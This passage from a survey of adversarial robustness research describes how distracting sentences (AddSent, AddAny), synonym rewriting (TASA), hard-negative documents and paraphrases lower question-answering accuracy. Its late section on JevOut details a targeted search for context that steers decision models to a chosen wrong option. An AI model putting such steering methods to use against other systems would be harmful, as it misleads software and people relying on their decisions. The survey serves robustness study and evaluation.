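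2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list with one fixed entry for each of 26 types. Every person becomes "Jeff Dean". The answer to the ABC question is a proper noun that the software did not recognize as a name, and for these the list has "Central Park".
3. It combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
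4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer. AddSent tries every remaining version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If none remains, it returns the original example.

AddSent needs only the model's answers. A variant, AddOneSent, needs no access to the model because it picks one of the approved sentences at random and uses the same text for every model.

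AddAny does not require the added words to be grammatical. It starts from ten random common words and changes them one position at a time, trying 20 other common words and every word of the question in each position. It keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1 over all the answers the model might return. This can take thousands of queries per example, and it requires access to the model's probabilities as well as its answer. AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words.

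Jia and Liang ran all four on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. They used BiDAF and Match-LSTM, another span-selecting network, each as a single model and as an ensemble of several trained copies.

| Adversary | Text added | Access to the model | Average F1 of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | about 76 |
| AddSent | Most damaging approved sentence | Answers | 31.3 |
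| AddOneSent | Random approved sentence | None | 43.4 |
| AddAny | Ten words, including question words | Probabilities | 6.7 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Probabilities | 46.1 |

### How far the scores fell

AddSent also lowered the scores of twelve models that Jia and Liang had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the highest score with the added sentences was 46.6. The logistic regression, the only model that was not a neural network, also fell, from 50.4 to 23.2.

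The AddAny score of 6.7 is lower, but it reflects a narrower weakness, because most of the word sequences worked well only against the model that guided the search. Sequences found against the single Match-LSTM reduced its score to 7.6, but the single BiDAF still scored 57.1 on them. The AddSent sentences transferred much better. The single BiDAF scored 40.2 on the sentences Jia and Liang selected as the worst for the Match-LSTM ensemble, compared with 34.3 on sentences selected against BiDAF itself and 45.7 on random ones. The models evidently shared a weakness that did not depend on a search.

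People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 on the original passages to 79.5 under AddSent, but that drop overstates the effect of the added sentences. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of each question, which gives people up to five chances to make a mistake unrelated to the added sentence. Someone who makes such a mistake on 4 percent of questions would make at least one in five attempts about 18 percent of the time. AddOneSent uses only one version of each question, and people scored 89.2 on it, only 3.4 points below their original score. The sixteen models average 46.6 on the same test, a loss of almost 29 points.

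When people missed an AddSent question that they had previously got right, only 27.3 percent of their new answers came from the added sentence. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the examples that the BiDAF ensemble had failed. The added sentence could pass for an answer in only one of them, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

### Which cue the models followed

For the four main models, 96.6 percent of the new wrong answers were spans of the added sentence. This figure does not establish why the models selected text from it. An AddSent sentence shares words with the question, usually contains a phrase of the right type, and comes last in the passage, and any of these features could have contributed.

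The added sentence seems to mislead models mainly because it shares words with the question. For example, one question asked how Kenya curbs corruption, and the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption." The model answered "corruption", even though the question asked for a method.

Jia and Liang then compared the questions a model still answered correctly after the sentence was added with those it started getting wrong. For the BiDAF ensemble, 41.5 percent of the first group shared an exact sequence of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0 percent of the second. The ensemble also did better on short questions, with those of eight words or fewer making up 32.7 percent of the first group and 11.8 percent of the second. Jia and Liang attribute this to AddSent always changing at least one word of the question. The added sentence still matches most of a long question,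 but it may bear almost no resemblance to a short one.

On this account, the evidence and the added sentence compete on how well they match the question, as the Chicago sentence did in the softmax example. The account assumes that short questions and questions that repeat the passage differ from the rest only in how their words match, but they may also be easier. Jia and Liang counted only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, but that does not separate confident answers from lucky ones. Their definition of a success would also include examples that AddSent returned unchanged. Short questions have fewer words to alter, so AddSent may have returned those examples unchanged more often, which would produce the same pattern.

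Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, found no effect of question length when they changed the wording of the passage without adding anything. That fits the idea that question length matters when the added sentence is built from the question, though they tested different models.

The difference between AddAny and AddCommon is better evidence, because it comes from an experiment. Both add ten words chosen by the same kind of search, but only AddAny can choose from the question's words. The four models averaged 6.7 under AddAny and 46.1 under AddCommon. AddCommon still lowered the average by about 30 points, so words shared with the question cannot be the only cause of failure.

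In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT and BiDAF on SQuAD, then edited the sentence that contains the answer. They removed either the words it shared with the question or everything except those words and the answer. They left the rest of the passage intact.

| Edit to the answer sentence | Change in F1, BERT | Change in F1, BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| Remove shared names | −4.2 | −6.3 |
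| Remove other shared content words | −16.7 | −24.5 |
| Keep only shared names and the answer | −15.9 | −18.0 |
| Keep only other shared content words and the answer | −1.8 | +4.3 |

In one example, the passage has a sentence about an event at the Moscone Center, located in San Francisco, and the question is which city the Center is in. Reduced to its shared content words, the sentence reads "Was located San Francisco" and no longer mentions the Center. Yet this kind of edit lowered BERT's score by less than two points.

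Cao and colleagues' conclusion that both models can answer from shared keywords alone is a little too strong. Such a short fragment leaves the model few things to select besides the answer, and the model no longer has to work out where the answer starts and ends. Keeping only the names gives the model the same help, but it still lost 15.9 points, so the content words do matter. The drop after removing the content words is harder to interpret, because a word like "located" also carries part of the meaning that a careful reader would need.

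### Training on the added sentences

If models fail because ordinary training data never penalizes them for matching words, training on misleading sentences might fix the problem. Jia and Liang tried this with BiDAF. Crowdsourcing sentences for the whole training set was too expensive, so they used the raw sentences from the first three steps of AddSent and trained a new model on the original examples and the ones with added sentences.

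AddSentMod is another version of the test, made to find out what the model had learned. It puts the misleading sentence at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean".

| Test | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD and raw AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training nearly closed the gap on AddSent, but most of the improvement disappeared on AddSentMod. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

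The model may have learned to give a low score to a last sentence that closely resembles the question. It probably didn't learn to ignore every last sentence, because it would then also have failed ordinary questions whose evidence comes last, and its score on the original test fell by only 0.7.

AddSentMod changes both the position and the fake answers, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Wang and Bansal (2018) separated the two in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. They put the misleading sentence in different places and tested a stronger version of BiDAF, which had an extra self-attention layer and word vectors from a pre-trained language model.

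They also built better training data, called AddSentDiverse. They inserted each misleading sentence at a random point in the passage and drew the fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type. They could replace a location with any other location in the data, whereas AddSent always uses "Chicago". Misleading examples made up 20 percent of the training set.

| Training data | Original SQuAD | Sentence at the end | Sentence at the front | Sentence at random | Front, with other fake answers |
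|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Moving the misleading sentence to the front of the passage lowered the score of the model trained with AddSent by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. Most of what the model had learned from AddSent was therefore about the sentence's position. The model trained only on SQuAD did about equally badly wherever the sentence was, so training on AddSent had introduced position as a new cue.

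AddSentDiverse removed that cue, and the scores became almost the same wherever the misleading sentence appeared. When Wang and Bansal kept the varied fake answers but always inserted the sentence at the front of the training passages, the model scored 79.8 on test passages with the sentence at the front and 60.2 on those with it at the end. Always inserting it in the middle during training worked almost as well as random placement, with scores above 74 whether the test sentence was at the front or the end.

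Training on AddSentDiverse was not enough by itself. Antonyms such as "domestic" and "foreign" have similar word vectors because they appear in similar contexts. Wang and Bansal therefore gave the model two extra features for each word in the question and passage, which mark whether the other text contains a synonym or an antonym of it. They report that these features increase robustness only in combination with misleading training examples, but their results don't support this very well. On AddSent, the features added 2.2 points to the model trained normally and 2.0 points to the one trained on AddSentDiverse. The combination had a clearer benefit on the original SQuAD questions, where the features recovered the point that the model had lost by training on misleading examples.

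Judged by the remaining errors under AddSent, the repair was fairly thorough. In 63.7 percent of them, the model also got the question wrong without an added sentence, and in 33.3 percent it took its answer from the added sentence.

But all of these test sentences still came from AddSent's method of rewriting the question. SQuAD's crowdworkers had to write questions in their own words, so in the augmented training data, a sentence that nearly copies the question is often the misleading one. A model could score well by avoiding such sentences, without checking whether the names and dates agree. A simple test would be to rewrite the real evidence to closely repeat the question. This should make the question easier for a model that checks the details and harder for one that avoids near-copies.

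### Rewriting the evidence as well

AddSent leaves the evidence sentence unchanged, so the evidence still matches the question. TASA, an attack built by Cao and colleagues, weakens that match and strengthens a competing one.

TASA first replaces pronouns with the names they stand for. Then it swaps the content words that the answer sentence shares with the question for synonyms, so that "Tesla investigated" might become "Tesla looked into". It starts with the words whose removal most lowers the model's probability for the right answer. Finally, it appends an altered copy of the original answer sentence to the passage, keeping the shared words but changing the names and the answer ("Charlie investigated"). At each step TASA tries many replacements and keeps those that most reduce the model's performance, and a separate model filters out passages in which the question no longer seems answerable.

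An attack that combined a misleading added sentence with synonyms lowered BERT's F1 on SQuAD from 88.2 to 50.9. SpanBERT-large, a larger model based on BERT with pretraining designed for spans, fell from 94.0 to 65.5. Each part of the attack was much weaker alone, with BERT scoring 70.9 when only the sentence was added and 67.7 when only the synonyms were used.

In another variant, Cao and colleagues changed the names in the added sentence but left the real answer in it. BERT's F1 was then 68.9, 18 points higher than under the full attack. They interpret this as a sign that the model still took its answer from the added sentence, which now contained the right words even though it was about somebody else.

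The main problem with TASA is that its changes to a passage may make the original answer wrong. When 63 people checked a sample of its SQuAD passages, they judged that the original answer still held in only 79.1 percent of cases. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore have been reasonable readings of the altered passage. The true share of valid passages is uncertain, because the same people put the figure at only 85.9 percent for a competing method that adds text but leaves the original passage intact. This suggests that they sometimes misjudged valid examples.

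Language models have since made such edits easier to write, but people still have to check them. *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself* (2023) builds the test set *ShortcutQA* by having GPT-4 insert distractors, reduce the overlap between question and evidence, and move the answer further from the words that help locate it. The set started with 600 questions from SQuAD and NewsQA, and 490 remained after a manual check that the original answer still held.

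### Scores of pre-trained and current models

Pretrained models do much better on AddSent than the networks of 2017, but their scores still drop a lot. The newest scores come from *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), a course project at the University of Texas at Austin that tested ELECTRA, a model pretrained to spot replaced words. The table shows exact match scores for models trained on SQuAD without any misleading sentences.

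| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 80.9 | 57.8 | 23.1 | Cao and colleagues |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.3 | 73.9 | 14.4 | Cao and colleagues |
| ELECTRA-small | 78.2 | 54.0 | 24.2 | Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh |
| ELECTRA-base | 85.5 | 68.9 | 16.6 | Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh |

Larger models lose fewer points, but size explains only part of the difference. BERT-base loses 6.5 points more than ELECTRA-base, although both have about 110 million parameters.

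These numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2017. Jia and Liang counted each model's worst result per question. Cao and colleagues used 3,560 examples, which must include several versions of many of the 1,000 questions, and apparently averaged over them. This difference probably explains much of the gap between BERT-base's F1 of 64.6 in their tests and the 54.0 reported in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020).

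That paper also includes AddOneSent, which does not select the worst version, so that choice cannot distort the comparison with people. BERT-base scored 64.8. RoBERTa-large, a larger model of the same kind, did best after extra pretraining on deliberately perturbed inputs. It scored 81.4, the higher of two printed numbers, which must be the F1 score. People had scored 89.2.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also trained ELECTRA-base on a mixture of SQuAD and AddSent examples. They report an exact match of 88.4 on AddSent, or 89.9 when the model is also trained to separate the right name from others of the same type. These scores should not count as a solution. The mixture contained 10,570 SQuAD examples, the exact size of the SQuAD development set from which AddSent takes its questions, and 1,779 AddSent examples, almost exactly half of the 3,560 available. Unless they kept all versions of a question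 on the same side of the split, the model had already seen many of the test questions with their answers. Their breakdown of errors is also unreliable, since one table implies an accuracy of about 54 percent on AddSent and another about 41 percent.

*Power in Numbers* (2024) examined 100 wrong answers from a model that had never trained on misleading sentences, and traced 96 to the added sentence. One added sentence was about elephants, while the passage was about government committees.

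There is little evidence about current language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports results for Meta's models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on Jia and Liang's test and on questions that people wrote to defeat models. All three models did substantially worse on these question-answering tests than on ordinary SQuAD, both before and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The text gives no separate figure for Jia and Liang's test. The models did not show a similar loss on misleading pairs of paraphrases, so scale had removed the reliance on shared words in judging paraphrases but apparently not in answering questions.

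There appears to be no published AddSent score for a language model released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use the test to compare training methods, as in *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025), which also uses later variants, including one that appends the evidence sentence with its answer deleted. The closest result for GPT-4 comes from *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), where four whole paragraphs of misleading text lowered its F1 from 91.1 to 77.0. Anyone who tested a current model on AddSent would also need to check the score against newly written sentences, because the originals have been public since 2017 and the model may have seen them in training.

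## Distracting documents in language model prompts

A language model that answers from search results usually receives several documents, and its prompt may contain hundreds. A retrieval system selects them because they resemble the question, so some may be irrelevant. To test these models, experimenters add whole misleading documents to the prompt, much as AddSent adds a misleading sentence to a passage.

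A typical test prompt has one gold passage, which contains the answer, and many distractors. Experimenters grade the distractors by how closely they match the question. For a question about Tesla's move in 1880, a close distractor might describe his later move to New York, and a distant one might be about whale hunting. Neutral filler, such as a repeated sentence about the weather, pads the prompt to a fixed length.

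Adding a document makes the prompt longer, increases the number of documents competing with the gold passage, and may move the gold passage further from the question. If accuracy falls, any of these changes could be the cause, and filler documents help separate their effects. Replacing filler with distractors keeps the prompt the same length, adding filler changes little except the length, and moving the gold passage changes only its position.

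### Position of the gold passage

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) varied the position of the document containing the answer within the prompt. Models used it best when it was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle.

Newer models show much less position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents and put the gold document in five different positions. On English questions, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With only 500 questions, a two-point gap may well be chance. In Arabic, however, DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points.

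Explanations for the dip in the middle differ. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the architecture, before any training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares only its main title with Liu's paper, attributes it to the kinds of retrieval that the training data require. If the architecture creates the dip, the small gaps in the largest models suggest that training can mostly overcome it. Position may also matter less in real retrieval, because it affects the distractors as well as the gold passage. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues for this point.

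Position still has a large effect when the surrounding text competes with the task. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed school arithmetic problems in the middle or at the end of long prompts, with 50 problems per condition. When 8,000 tokens of other unanswered problems filled the prompt, both models solved every problem at the end, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 68 percent in the middle and MiMo-V2.5-Pro solved 44 percent. When the filler problems came with worked solutions, moving the problem to the middle lowered accuracy by only 2 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8 points for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. With 64,000 tokens of this solved filler, the loss grew to 32 points for MiMo-V2.5-Pro but hardly changed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

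Adding a second copy of the problem at the end of the prompt brought accuracy back to within 4 points of its level when the problem appeared only at the end. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76 percent of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the real problem was in the middle, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. Those models often seem to have solved the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues moved the question along with the facts, whereas Li and colleagues kept the question at the end and moved only the evidence. The large drops are therefore weak evidence that current models overlook a gold passage in the middle.

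### Random and similar distractors

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that adding irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems lowered models' accuracy. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on a much broader set of tasks, using 2,766 questions from eleven datasets covering retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use.

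Each question appears in four versions: without distractors, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with hard negatives, which resemble the question but don't help answer it. The retrieval datasets already included hard negatives. For the reasoning and alignment datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and a filter discarded any that changed the answer or revealed it.

MuSiQue, one of the retrieval datasets, contains questions that require combining several passages. The last column of the table gives the relative drop in each model's average over all eleven datasets when hard negatives are present.

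| Model | MuSiQue, no distractors | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives | Fall in overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 | 40.5% |
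| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 | 43.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 8.1 | 80.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest without distractors, and random text barely affected it, but hard negatives more than halved its MuSiQue score. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b fell far less with hard negatives. Accuracy without distractors is evidently a poor predictor of accuracy with them.

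The 80.6 percent fall, which the paper's abstract rounds to 80, is larger than the typical loss. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which one very low score can lower sharply, and one of this model's tool-use scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls by about 45 percent.

The closest comparison with Shi and colleagues' test is on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the hard negatives are irrelevant documents about concepts in the problem. When these documents were added, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 and gpt-oss-120b's from 93.0 to 90.0, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 76.0 to 41.4. By 2025, irrelevant text had become a minor problem for some strong models, but not for all.

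Lee and colleagues also sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar the distractor was to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning before answering. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the models use the extra words to examine text that looks relevant.

They also suggest that reasoning longer when distractors are present makes answers worse. That doesn't follow from the correlation, because a confusing distractor could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer. The groups also mix random documents, chats and hard negatives, which differ in more than similarity. Extended reasoning can help with a different weakness. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive to the order of multiple-choice options with its thinking mode on.

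### Rewarding the use of the right evidence

Lee and colleagues tried to remove this weakness with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. An ordinary outcome reward depends only on the final answer and the required format, so a correct answer in that format earns the same reward whether the model found the evidence, remembered the fact or guessed.

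Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) gives a model an extra reward for identifying the helpful information in its prompt. The model must copy or paraphrase this information into a marked part of its reasoning, and it earns the reward if a second model finds that the text matches a reference. The table gives the average scores with hard negatives.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
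|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE adds about two points in each case. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement comes from the outcome reward. Supervised training on worked examples does much worse and leaves both Qwen models below their starting scores.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B did worse with RARE than with the outcome reward alone on all three retrieval datasets, where finding evidence should matter most, but the averages don't show this. On MuSiQue, it scored 30.3 with RARE and 34.3 without it. Two of the printed numbers also look wrong. The average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with RARE and random documents should be about 44.7, going by the eleven scores beside it. Qwen3-30B's MuSiQue score with hard negatives before training is 46.5 in the training results but 22.2 in the main comparison,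 although the paper describes the model as the same in both.

Even a perfect score on the extra reward would not prove that the answer came from the evidence, because a model can copy the right sentence and still answer from memory. To test this, an experimenter would have to edit the evidence and see whether the answer changes.

### How many distractors it takes

Prompts in *Lost in the Noise* either contain hard negatives or don't. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the share of the prompt made up of hard negatives while keeping its length fixed. Each prompt contains a gold passage and enough distractors, of 100 to 150 tokens each, to reach a set length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens.

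Easy distractors repeat a line about green grass and blue sky, and random distractors are arbitrary Wikipedia passages. Gao and colleagues found hard distractors by running a word-based search of Wikipedia for each question and using GPT-4o-mini to remove any passage that contained the answer. They shuffled all the passages to average out the effect of position and tested 200 questions in each condition.

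The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens for different percentages of hard distractors, with easy distractors making up the rest of the prompt. The last column divides the accuracy loss at 10 percent by the loss at 100 percent. This ratio would be 0.10 if every hard distractor reduced accuracy equally.

| Model | 0% hard | 1% hard | 10% hard | 100% hard | Share of loss by 10% |
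|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

Half or more of the loss comes from the first tenth of the distractors. That tenth is about 100 passages, since a prompt of this length holds roughly 1,000, so the title's image of a single drop is misleading. In a 4,000-token prompt, a tenth is about three passages, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.5 with them and 89.0 without them.

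For this model, the number of hard passages seems to matter more than their share of the prompt. About 25 hard passages fill 40 percent of an 8,000-token prompt, 20 percent of a 16,000-token prompt, 10 percent of a 32,000-token prompt and 5 percent of a 64,000-token prompt. Accuracy on Natural Questions at these four lengths was 86.5, 85.0, 80.0 and 82.5 percent. With about 100 hard passages, accuracy stayed between 72.5 and 78.0 percent in prompts from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The early losses therefore look steep partly because the first step on the scale adds many passages.

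Gao and colleagues explain the curve through the competition for softmax weight. If *p* is the share of hard distractors, the weight of the gold passage is

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)a + pb + c}$$

Here *a* is the distractors' total weight relative to the gold passage if all of them were easy, *b* is the same quantity if all were hard, and *c* is the contribution from the rest of the prompt. Each additional hard distractor raises the denominator by the same amount, so the fraction falls fastest when the denominator is small.

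In the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that respond most strongly to the gold passage, hard distractors scored 5.83 higher on average than easy ones. A hard token therefore gets about *e*<sup>5.83</sup>, or 340, times the weight of an easy one. When hard passages make up 10 percent of the distractors, they receive about 97 percent of the weight on distractors.

This accounts for the general shape, but accuracy does not follow attention closely. The formula predicts the steepest loss at the beginning, and the measured advantage of hard distractors was largest at 1 percent, but Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.5 points there. A model can apparently lose a good deal of attention on the gold passage before it starts giving wrong answers.

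Whether a text is neutral also depends on the model and the question. In prompts of 128,000 tokens, replacing the repeated filler with random Wikipedia passages lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 68.0 to 44.5, while Qwen3-Next-80B's stayed at 91.5. On HotpotQA, whose questions can require several facts, the same change lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy from 90.0 to 69.0, and hard distractors did not lower it further.

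This complicates Gao and colleagues' conclusion about filtering. In one experiment they began with 131,000 tokens, 80 percent of them in hard passages, and gradually removed the hard passages. In another they began with 20 percent in hard passages and removed random passages, keeping the hard ones. Accuracy rose about equally in both until the prompt was down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard passages gave higher accuracy only at 27,000 tokens, when hard passages made up 3 percent of that prompt and 97 percent of the other.

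Gao and colleagues infer that partial filtering helps mostly by shortening the prompt, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of length. In one, the random passages they removed were also distractors. In another, they shortened the prompt while keeping the proportion of hard passages constant, which also removed about four fifths of the hard passages. Removing the repeated filler would come closer to changing only the length, since the filler competes least for attention.

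### Added context and fixed choices

The distractors described so far came from existing documents or were written without regard to how a particular model would respond. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) searched for additions that steer a model toward a specific wrong answer. They targeted decision models, which assign a probability to each option in a fixed list so that other software can act on the choice. One of the four is Jev, a hosted model from TypeSafe AI, and the other three run on small open models.

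For each question that a system first answers correctly, the procedure selects the most probable wrong option as a fixed target. A language model, Gemma4-12B, then writes a background sentence that should make this option more plausible without making it correct. The sentence goes into or before the original text, which otherwise stays the same. The procedure keeps the additions that most raise the target's probability relative to the most probable other option, and extends them to at most four sentences, with up to 64 evaluations per question.

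In one example, a question asked for a definition in climate ethics, and Jev gave the correct option a probability of 0.97. With an added sentence about consequences for later generations, it chose the target with a probability of 0.54.

Across seven datasets, the search redirected 61.4 percent of Jev's 508 initially correct decisions, and between 64.9 and 73.2 percent for the other systems. High initial confidence gave limited protection, as 45.5 percent of the decisions where Jev had put at least 0.9 on the correct option still flipped. Some of the datasets test knowledge and have no passage, but the effect also appeared on MuSR, where the answer depends on a story and Jev's rate was 62.3 percent.

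These rates show how often a determined search can find misleading context, not how often ordinary context misleads a model. A single sentence redirected only 2.2 percent of Jev's decisions when it was written without knowledge of the target, compared with 16.9 percent when the target was known.

These results depend on the correct option staying correct after the text is expanded. Xu and colleagues first checked this with a separate run of Gemma4-12B, which was given the original text, the expanded text and the correct answer, but not the target, and had to solve the expanded question itself. Three people then judged 250 successful additions, mixed with 100 that had passed this check but failed to redirect a model, without knowing which were which. A majority found 91.6 percent of the successful additions natural, compatible with the original answer and free of decisive new evidence, compared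 with 93.0 percent of the unsuccessful ones.

The human check is good evidence that most of the redirections are real errors. If the search had worked mainly by finding additions that changed the correct answer, the successful additions should have failed the check far more often than the others. Even if 8.4 percent of Jev's redirections are invalid, about 56 percent of its initially correct decisions would still have flipped.

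The validation is less convincing for individual questions. The checker is the same model that wrote the additions, so it may share the writer's mistakes, and its instructions allow circumstantial evidence for the wrong option. Such evidence is harmless when the question asks for a definition. But in a murder mystery or a legal argument, where the correct option is the most plausible one, a new clue can legitimately make the wrong option more plausible, and people may disagree about when it becomes as plausible as the correct one. Some of the questions are at graduate level, and the paper does not describe the annotators' expertise.

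The annotators also judged whether a given answer remained correct, which is easier than finding it. Jia and Liang had people answer the altered questions themselves, so they could compare how far people's and models' scores fell. Xu and colleagues report no such comparison, so their results show that the models can be steered away from the correct option, but not how much better a careful reader would do with the same text.

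## Rewording the evidence or the question

Rewording changes the evidence sentence or the question, whereas a distractor gives the model other text to choose from. Some rewordings preserve the correct answer, but adding a single word such as "almost" can change it.

### Paraphrases and Wikipedia revisions

Machine translation is an easy way to reword a whole passage. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, translated SQuAD passages sentence by sentence into each of twelve languages and back into English. They kept a translated passage only if it still contained all the reference answers to at least one of its questions. RoBERTa-large lost 1.6 percent of its F1 score when the passages were translated through Spanish and 20.1 percent when they were translated through Hindi. The loss was under 5 percent for eight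 of the twelve languages.

In one original passage, David Tappan died in 1803 and Joseph Willard, the president of Harvard, died a year later, in 1804. The question is when Willard died. In the paraphrase, Willard still dies "a year later", but the date 1804 is given only for the struggle over the two men's successors. RoBERTa-large changed its answer from 1804 to 1803, as it would if it chose a date near the question's words. A person could still work out 1804, but the paraphrase made the question harder by requiring arithmetic.

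Many of the other failures came from the paraphrase rather than the model. Wu and colleagues sampled 247 questions that RoBERTa-large answered correctly from the original passage and incorrectly from the paraphrase. A person could still answer only 53 of them correctly from the paraphrase.

The headline result, a loss of more than 41 percent for every model, comes from a selected set of 158 questions. GPT-3.5 chose them from RoBERTa-large's failures as questions that a person could probably still answer. On this set, DeBERTa-large's F1 fell from 93.6 to 49.7. Questions that one model gets wrong are likely to be hard for similar models too. GPT-3.5's choices also had a precision of only 0.69, so nearly a third of the questions may not have been answerable by a person. The result is evidence that these models share weaknesses, but it doesn't show that paraphrasing usually halves their scores.

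Training on paraphrased passages raised F1 on this set by 2 to 6 points for the four larger models. Their scores on the original passages also rose, and the gap between the two sets of scores changed by less than 1.5 points. The extra training seems to have improved their reading comprehension in general without making them less sensitive to paraphrase.

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used rewordings made by real editors. They compared successive revisions of the Wikipedia articles behind nine datasets, found paragraphs that matched a dataset's passages, and substituted the edited versions. They again required all the reference answers to at least one question to remain in the text. They tested 42 models in total.

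All sixteen BERT-like models lost only 0.2 to 1.5 percent of their F1 score on the two versions of SQuAD. Wu and colleagues then compared questions that at least one of these models got wrong only after the edits with questions that all of them still got right. The mix of editing purposes, from copy-editing to vandalism, did not differ significantly between the two groups. The location of the edit mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged for 71.5 percent of the answerable questions that the models still got right, but for only 34.5 percent of those that a model newly got wrong.

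People could still find the correct answer in 86 percent of the 210 failures that Wu and colleagues checked. This rate is much higher than for the translated passages, but it covers only edited passages on which a model had failed.

To test language models, they built two challenge sets from edits that had misled the BERT-like models. They counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2 to 85.9 percent on the first set and from 80.1 to 75.1 percent on the second. Gemma-7B had the largest relative loss on the first set, falling from 82.1 to 68.4 percent, and Falcon-7B had the largest on the second, falling from 32.8 to 23.5 percent. Larger models did not reliably lose less than smaller ones.

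If about 14 percent of the challenge questions no longer had a valid answer, as in the sample of 210, those questions alone could explain GPT-4o's loss of 7 points on the first set. They could explain all of Gemma-7B's loss of 13.7 points only if the model had answered nearly all of them correctly before the edits and wrongly afterwards.

Wu and colleagues tested thirteen language models on the seven other datasets without selecting passages based on earlier failures. The average relative loss ranged from 3.9 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, to 22.2 percent on DROP, whose questions require counting, comparing or calculating. They conclude that natural edits impair numerical reasoning. But an edit that corrects a date can change which of two battles came first while leaving both names in the passage. Such a passage would still meet the requirement that the original answer appear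 in it, and the human check covered only SQuAD 2.0.

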